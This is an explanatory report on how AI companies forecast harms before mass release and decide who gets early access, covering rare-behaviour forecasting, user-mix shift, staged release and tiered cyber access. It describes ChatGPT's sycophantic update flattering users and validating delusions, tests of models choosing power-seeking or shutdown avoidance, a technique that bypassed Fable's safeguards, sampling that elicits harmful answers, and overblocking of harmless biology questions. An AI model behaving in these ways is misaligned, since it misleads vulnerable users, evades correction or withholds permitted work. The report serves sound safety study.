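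Other evidence shows that people who are more familiar with AI are not always less worried about it. In Anthropic's earlier survey of about 81,000 Claude users, among the people AI helped, those who gained more speed worried more about being replaced. That survey compares users with each other, while the Public Record compares users with non-users, and a person can use AI every day without gaining much speed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is growing among young adults, who are also the most likely to use chatbots.

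Enthusiasts can easily miss how people's reluctance holds back AI adoption. In the Public Record, 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work on the tasks where they rated it most highly. A product team that expected people to use AI wherever it was capable would overestimate how fast these people would adopt it. The team might then be surprised when an employer's mandate or a default rollout brought in many unwilling users at once.

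### What reaches policymakers

There is little evidence on policymakers' own use of AI or how it affects their beliefs. The expectations study compared employees with the public and had no separate sample of legislators or officials. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* included researchers who specialise in AI policy, but they may not resemble the legislators who vote on it. There seems to be no comparable survey that links legislators' own use of AI to what they expect from it.

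It is hard to guess how much legislators use AI from their age or income. Chatbot use falls with age and rises with income, so the two trends point in opposite directions for a well-paid legislator of 60. Legislators may also use AI through their staff, such as when an aide drafts a briefing with it. Nobody has shown that lawmakers underrate AI because they never use it, though this popular idea could be true.

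Officials can misjudge ordinary use because of what they hear from others, regardless of their own habits. Suppose a government asks for comments on a new AI rule that affects 100,000 people. A thousand of them are heavy users whose trade association urges them to respond, and 5% do, submitting 50 comments. One in 10,000 of the other 99,000 responds, which adds about ten. The heavy users are 1% of the people affected but submit five sixths of the comments, so an official who counted comments would learn mainly about the association and very little about everyone else.

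Some of those who stand to lose most are especially hard to hear from, including people who never learned that they lost a job because of AI and people in the middle of a delusion. Organised groups can also lead officials to overestimate the harm. For example, a union whose members have already lost work to AI may give officials too bleak a picture of occupations where little has changed.

The Public Record suggests that officials who listened only to enthusiasts would underestimate the public's worry about AI, but not its support for government involvement. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in private life. Nearly two thirds of this group called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. They worried less than the public about every harm on Anthropic's list, trusted AI companies more and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI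 development. But 74% of them wanted government involvement in AI, close to the 71% of all Americans, and their views on eight specific areas of regulation were nearly the same as everyone else's.

Officials who heard only from these people would therefore be about right on how many Americans want the government involved, but they would underestimate how worried the public is. They also might not realise that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI develops. Governments depend on those companies for much of their information. Anthropic designed the expectations study, the Economic Index Survey and the Public Record. The low trust figure suggests that it does publish unflattering answers, but officials who relied on all three sources would still have answers only to the questions that one company chose to ask.

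### Ahead of other users, or different from them

Early adopters' expectations would be useful for predicting ordinary use if everyone else were on the same path a year or two behind. McCrory reportedly estimates that Anthropic's use of AI is about 18 months ahead of the wider economy. Taken literally, the estimate means that an average firm should be working in early 2028 much as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

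Some evidence supports the idea of a common path. Respondents to the Economic Index Survey expected AI to take on about the same additional share of their tasks over the next year, whether or not their occupation was already highly exposed to it. A construction manager and a software engineer, for example, expected similar progress from different starting points. The link between delegation and optimism also hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude. It should have weakened if it came purely from early adopters' enthusiasm. However, length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, and all these people had already chosen Claude.

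However, McCrory also said that early adopters are mainly highly paid, highly skilled people. They may gain more from AI because their expertise helps them direct it and catch its errors, and others won't acquire that expertise through time alone. If people who benefit most from AI also tend to adopt it first, later users will save less time even after years of practice. The construction manager's forecast of progress may also be wrong.

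An experiment could help settle whether people who volunteer to use AI are just ahead of their colleagues or benefit more from it. An employer could give AI agents and training to a randomly chosen half of the staff who had not asked for them, and compare both halves after a year to estimate the time saved. Suppose volunteers at the same firm save eight hours a week. If the reluctant staff with agents save seven, that would suggest the volunteers had just started earlier, whereas a saving of one hour would suggest that agents are more useful to volunteers. The volunteers and the reluctant staff would need to do similar work with the same model, because otherwise an improvement in AI could look like reluctant users catching up.

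Researchers looking beyond a single firm could compare people by the year they started using AI, as a good study of chatbot harms would. If later starters begin slowly but eventually match the early adopters' results, that would support the idea of a common path. A lasting gap between people in similar jobs would suggest that the early adopters were unusual. The researchers would also have to track people who stopped using AI.

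Anthropic's staff may judge some questions about AI better than others. They could be right about what it will be able to do by 2030, too optimistic about how quickly firms will use it, and poorly placed to judge who will get hurt. Few of them use a chatbot the way an isolated teenager or someone in a first episode of psychosis would. Even if ordinary workers later save as much time with AI as Anthropic's engineers do now, that would be little evidence about whether chatbots are safe for such people.

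Half of the American adults in the expectations study answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, so researchers can also test those forecasts against events soon. Anthropic's employees answered only about 2030, and checking their forecasts will take three years longer.

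## What a small release can and cannot reveal about mass use

Before releasing a new system to everyone, an AI company can try it with a small group. This trial can miss a harm if the group uses the system too little for rare harms to appear, or if its members differ from the people who will use the system later. A larger trial is more likely to reveal rare harms, but adding more of the same kinds of participants doesn't make the group more representative.

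### What zero harms can rule out

Suppose a company observes one million user-months and sees no cases of a serious harm. If each user-month independently carries a probability p of harm, then by the earlier formula, the chance of seeing no cases in n user-months is about e^(−np). This is about 5% when np equals 3, so if the true rate were above 3/n, the company would see at least one case more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three and treat 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence. For one million user-months, the limit is three cases per million. At that rate, 100 million user-months of mass use would produce about 300 cases.

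The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without one can rule out a risk above 1%, but not a risk of 0.5%.

The rule gives an upper limit, not a forecast, since the true rate may be zero. Under the same rule, a company would need 30 million user-months without a case to rule out more than ten cases in 100 million user-months. That trial would be almost a third as large as the use whose risks it was meant to predict.

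The limit is higher if the company overlooks some cases. If it notices only one case in five, observing none is compatible with a rate of up to 15 per million user-months. The length of the trial also matters, because a harm that takes a year to develop can't be detected in one month, even among a million users. A trial of 83,000 people for a year provides about the same number of user-months and could detect it. In the collected accounts of mental health harm described earlier, the median length of use was 12 months.

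### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting a chatbot's failures doesn't show how close it came to failing on other requests. It may refuse two dangerous requests, even though it would answer the first once in a thousand attempts and the second once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses such differences in probability to predict failures that have not happened yet.

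They begin with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's answer to that query shows a particular behaviour. A researcher can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the bad answers. Some proxies are cheaper, such as the probability the model assigns to one specific harmful sentence. The researchers then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

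ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.9 when p is one in a thousand and 0.4 when p is one half.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approaches one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If its location is μ and its scale is β, the share of queries scoring above x is

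S(x) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

For large x, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − e^(−ε) is approximately ε when ε is small. So S(x) is approximately e^(−(x − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log S(x) ≈ ax + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The researchers estimate a and b by fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then

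log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's equation has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here. The final step converts the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test of 1,000 queries finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.00001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. A line through these two points has a = −4.51 and b = −15.6.

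| Number of queries | Score that one query in that number exceeds | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.00001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 0.016 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 0.083 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | 0.22 | Forecast |

No query in the test had more than a small chance of producing the behaviour, but the worst of a million queries is forecast to produce it about one time in five. With the sign of b as printed in the equation, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be over 99% instead of about 8%.

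### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the "worst-query risk", the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

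The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The method also worked on behaviour that did not depend on a malicious user. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot. They then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and the simpler method's by 0.12. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method had a smaller advantage where a forecast was most needed.

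These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 queries would have to extrapolate to a deployment at least a million times larger. Jones and colleagues think their method could do this, but they couldn't check because that would have required generating millions or billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum give reasons for caution even about shorter extrapolations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

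One cause of such errors is that a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A forecast based on a test without the attacks reflects only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts more accurate by training the model to fail more predictably, but they have tried this only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

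### Measuring very small probabilities directly

The forecasting method needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and obtaining them by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate them with less.

The researchers first showed that a single answer is weak evidence of a model's safety. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely words, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For the other four models, that share ranged from 18% to 99.5%.

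To avoid sampling so many answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity. The unsafe version produces harmful answers often, so a few hundred samples contain plenty of them. The researchers then correct for having used the wrong model. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. In symbols, with k sampled answers xᵢ,

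estimated probability = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p is the probability of the answer under the original model, q is its probability under the unsafe version, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful ones.

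They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the risk by several orders of magnitude. When they asked the model Phi-4 about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For one rewording with the same meaning, it was 19%. Two groups of users who tend to phrase the same request differently could therefore face very different risks.

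Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risk among queries they had set aside, and the predictions were close. But they had split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the test and the set-aside group, so nearly every set-aside query was a rewording of one in the test. Their method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. They tried it only on single exchanges with fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

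Both methods also measure what a model writes, not what happens to the person reading it. Someone may become dependent on a chatbot over six months without ever receiving an answer that a judge would call harmful.

### When the users change

Jones and colleagues assumed that each kind of query makes up the same share of queries in testing and in deployment, and they did not study what happens when it doesn't. They hoped that past queries would represent future ones for many risks, but acknowledged that attackers may adapt and that people may use more capable models in new ways.

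A small release may not represent mass use if the people who use a system during the test differ from those who use it later, which is called a user-mix shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial includes nobody in a psychiatric crisis, but after release one query in 100,000 comes from someone who is. The two sets of queries would be 99.999% alike. But a service that answers 100 million queries a day would receive 1,000 a day from people in crisis, and the trial would not show how it answers them.

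In their password game, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. They also proved that two distributions can be very similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

A failure rate therefore depends on the queries as well as the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used artificial prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn against reading such figures as rates in actual use.

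OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations people had with an older model, removed the model's last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of bad answers and compared the results with what happened after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

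Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. This gap would be expected if people's use of chatbots had changed in the meantime, but it could also arise because WildChat users had volunteered to make their conversations public in return for free access.

Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors so far came mostly from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how the model searched the web, rather than from changes in users' conversations. Without the software differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. But each of these releases went to much the same people as the one before, so the test gives little indication of how well the method would work if a product suddenly reached a new population.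 Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that it would still work well.

Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures because the sample is too small. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

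### Reweighting by segment

If a company knows how its future users will differ from those in the trial, it can correct for part of the difference. It calculates the harm rate for each segment separately and then averages the rates, using each segment's expected share of future use in place of its share of the trial:

forecast rate = Σ sᵢ × hᵢ

Here sᵢ is segment i's share of exposure in mass use and hᵢ is the rate the company saw for that segment in the trial.

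Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolated people contribute 1% of a trial's million user-months but will contribute 10% of mass use.

| Segment | User-months in trial | Harms in trial | Harms per 100,000 user-months | Share of mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated people | 10,000 | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 20 | 2 | 90% |

The trial's overall rate is 2.3 harms per 100,000 user-months. Reweighting raises the forecast to 4.8, about twice as high.

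The corrected figure is less certain, however, because it depends heavily on three cases. With only three cases, the segment's true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 88 per 100,000 user-months, at 95% confidence. The forecast for mass use could therefore be anywhere from about 2.4 to 10.6, before allowing for uncertainty about the rate among other users. The smaller a segment's share of the trial is relative to its share of mass use, the more reweighting magnifies the effect of chance.

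If isolated people had contributed no user-months, the company would have no rate to reweight. Reweighting the pilot in the earlier three-segment example would correctly predict 1,700 of the 3,200 monthly harms, but it could not predict the 1,500 among late users. If the company assumed that late users have the same rate as the majority, it would forecast a total of 2,300. Importance sampling has the same limitation, since the unsafe model must be able to produce every answer that the original could.

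A trial can reveal almost as little about a segment with only a few participants. Suppose the 10,000 user-months from isolated people had produced no harm. By the rule of three, their rate could still be as high as 300 harms per million user-months. If they later contributed ten million user-months, they could suffer up to 3,000 harms. That is ten times the limit the rule gives for 100 million user-months if all users have the same rate.

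Reweighting also works only for characteristics the company records. It may know users' countries and ages but not whether they are lonely. The isolated people who join a trial may also differ from those who don't, just as drivers who already use Claude probably differ from other drivers.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, although several kinds of tests had suggested it was an improvement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

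OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

| Check before release | What OpenAI saw | Why the problem got through |
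|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good results | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version | It relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt "slightly off" | They did not explicitly identify sycophancy |

Testers were uneasy about the update, but its measurements were good, and OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

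OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

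The trial's clearest problem is that it measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then used ratings to help decide whether the training had worked. A larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The choice of participants may also have contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe who took part. Too little exposure doesn't explain the failure, since the behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise within days.

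Average ratings would also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the update harmed one user in 10,000 and slightly pleased the rest. A trial of 50,000 people would include about five harmed users. Even if all five gave the worst rating, they would lower the share of satisfied users by only 0.01 percentage points. Among 500 million users, the update would harm 50,000. Some of the harmed users might even rate the chatbot highly, since a person with a delusion may welcome agreement.

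The timing of the ratings also mattered. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may like a compliment when they rate it, even if it contributes to a bad decision a month later.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, although they were not typical users. They spent a long time with each new model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. A trial with a perfectly representative group could still have missed what they noticed if it recorded only ratings and usage.

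ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) summarises a later New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation reported that the company kept the behaviour because it brought users back. This partly fits OpenAI's explanation, because the company considered patterns of use, among other signals, in its trials. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The update lasted less than a week, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

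OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Another proposed change was an extra test phase for people who volunteer to give feedback. This could produce more detailed complaints than a thumbs-down button. But volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so the phase could make testers even less like the people who later rely on ChatGPT.

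OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Such a change can make an old test unrepresentative even if the same people keep using the product. By 2026, "emotional reliance" was one of the 20 kinds of bad answers that Williams and colleagues tried to forecast by replaying conversations. They predicted that its rate would fall slightly, from about 12.6 cases per 100,000 answers with the previous model to 10.6 with GPT-5.4. They later measured 32.1, more than double the previous model's rate.

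## Deciding who gets access first

In a staged deployment, an AI company releases a system to one group of users, then to larger or different groups, and decides between stages whether to continue. The company must choose who gets access first and how long everyone else waits. Economists have studied the waiting time more than the choice of users.

### An economic case for waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should switch to a technology that raises growth but may prove harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some of the sectors that adopted it then can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after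 learning that they harm students.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ₀ is the initial probability and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one, the probability after t quiet years is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

A sector should adopt once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. In a slightly simplified form, the condition is

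N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (dᵢ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and grow at rates G and g. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less people value output a year later. η is the probability that a sector can't switch back, and dᵢ is the yearly damage in sector i as a multiple of N. The bracket is the value today of everything a sector that can't switch back would lose. Sectors with low potential damage meet the condition first, so adoption should begin there.

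Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Half of the adopting sectors can't switch back, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. If no disaster occurs, their formulas give the following path.

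| Years | Probability of a disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At the lower growth rate, no sector should adopt for about 18 years. With faster growth, adoption should start slightly earlier but then spread more slowly, because the technology's potential damage grows along with its abilities. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future. This result depends on damages being large. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

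Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so the figure of 40 to 60 years is not a forecast. The argument for going slowly also holds only if waiting teaches people something and some adoption is irreversible.

Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because harmful uses can be profitable. For example, a social network could make money from AI that spreads disinformation and ruins a democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely when to adopt and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. To find it, a regulator needs a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous, as the European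 Union assumed when it drew up its list of high-risk uses.

### When learning requires adoption

In this model, people learn about a disaster at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows what changes if people can discover a harm only by using the technology.

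His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of full adoption, so adoption of 30% gives a 30% chance. When society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once if

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + w)b/(d + wb)

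Here w is the weight given to the second period. The term w(1 − μ)b is the value of continuing only if AI has proved safe. Gans's draft has a minus sign in the last denominator, which appears to be an error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1, d is 4 and w is 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If adoption reveals the harm and is reversible, the limit rises to 39%. The next table compares an optimistic planner, who puts the probability at 20%, with a pessimistic one, who puts it at 27%. The lab has an even chance of finding the harm.

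| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best initial adoption, optimist | Best initial adoption, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In a lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a lab | No | 0% | 0% |

The two papers therefore disagree most when the planner is pessimistic and people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait is strongest for harms that researchers can find without users and that society can't undo. For example, researchers can test before release whether a model can break into computers, but they can't test in a few weeks whether a year of conversations makes people dependent. Gans accepts that lab learning works for many physical products and medicines, but he doubts it can predict how people will change their behaviour in response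 to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that adoption in a few sectors might teach people about misuse, but leave this for future work.

Gans's case for full adoption assumes that learning rises in proportion to use. Suppose instead that releasing to 1% of eventual users had a 63% chance of revealing the harm, and that each further 1% had the same chance if the harm was still hidden. If adoption were reversible, the pessimist's best first release would then be to about 7% of users instead of 100%. So the need to learn from use can justify a small release without justifying a large one. But this holds only if the first 7% resemble everyone else, and neither model includes different kinds of user.

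In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles propose something closer to a small trial, in which developers would beta-test an algorithm to learn about its effects on other people before releasing it widely. According to Gans, the developer in their model can keep the cost down by making the trial as small as possible. A company has good reason to look for faults that annoy customers but less reason to look for harm to bystanders, so it may test too little. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that compulsory testing doesn't solve this by itself, but that combining it with legal liability for the harm comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap. A very small trial would still miss rare harms and those that arise only once enough people use the algorithm.

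### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

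The stages differed mainly in model size, since anyone could download each version. OpenAI also gave some universities early access to larger versions so they could study misuse and how to detect machine-written text. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That could mean the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary. Two graduate students had already published their own version of the full model in August, after spending about $50,000 on computing.

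### Defenders first

By 2026, AI companies were choosing some of their first users based on what those users protect. On 7 April, Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms rather than releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026).

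The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Fixing the flaws proved harder than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were probably on the way. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Having more people to write fixes would have helped them more than a longer head start.

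In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet security requirements and maintain code where an attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small clinic would not qualify, although it might use a partner's software.

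### Safeguards for most people, fewer for some

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it released two versions of one such model, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passed questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

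The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both because a technique could bypass Fable's safeguards. Both were back by 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Fable's safeguards were also stopping harmless work, so in August Anthropic cut its blocks on biology questions by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fifty security partners were unlikely to reveal either problem, since few of them had reason to attack the safeguards or ask about biology.

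Anthropic kept this division when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Access to the restricted abilities therefore depends on what work people do rather than how long they wait, and most users may never get them.

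OpenAI vets individuals as well as organisations. In April, it began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, which refused requests such as writing a working attack on a known flaw.
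- Vetted defenders could get help with that kind of attack in order to check a repair on systems they were authorised to test.
- A smaller group protecting critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised trial break-ins.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. OpenAI also required vetted users to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who took over an account would gain its privileges. Testers had already used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws, but OpenAI did not say how many.

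The restrictions mattered more with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers of its full cyber abilities included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI still blocked advanced uses, such as creating new attacks, at launch.

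### Warning defenders about weak cryptography

A company can also give a warning before it releases the model that prompted it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public statement doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods.

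Defenders can act on this warning without knowing the details, because organisations can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. With an ordinary software flaw, a programmer has to know where it is to repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

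Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attacks affected no systems in use, so publishing them put few people at risk.

Partial disclosure in December had drawbacks. Attackers now know there is something to find, even without a method. The public also struggled to interpret the warnings. Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain that the discovery was separate from research Anthropic had published the same week, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

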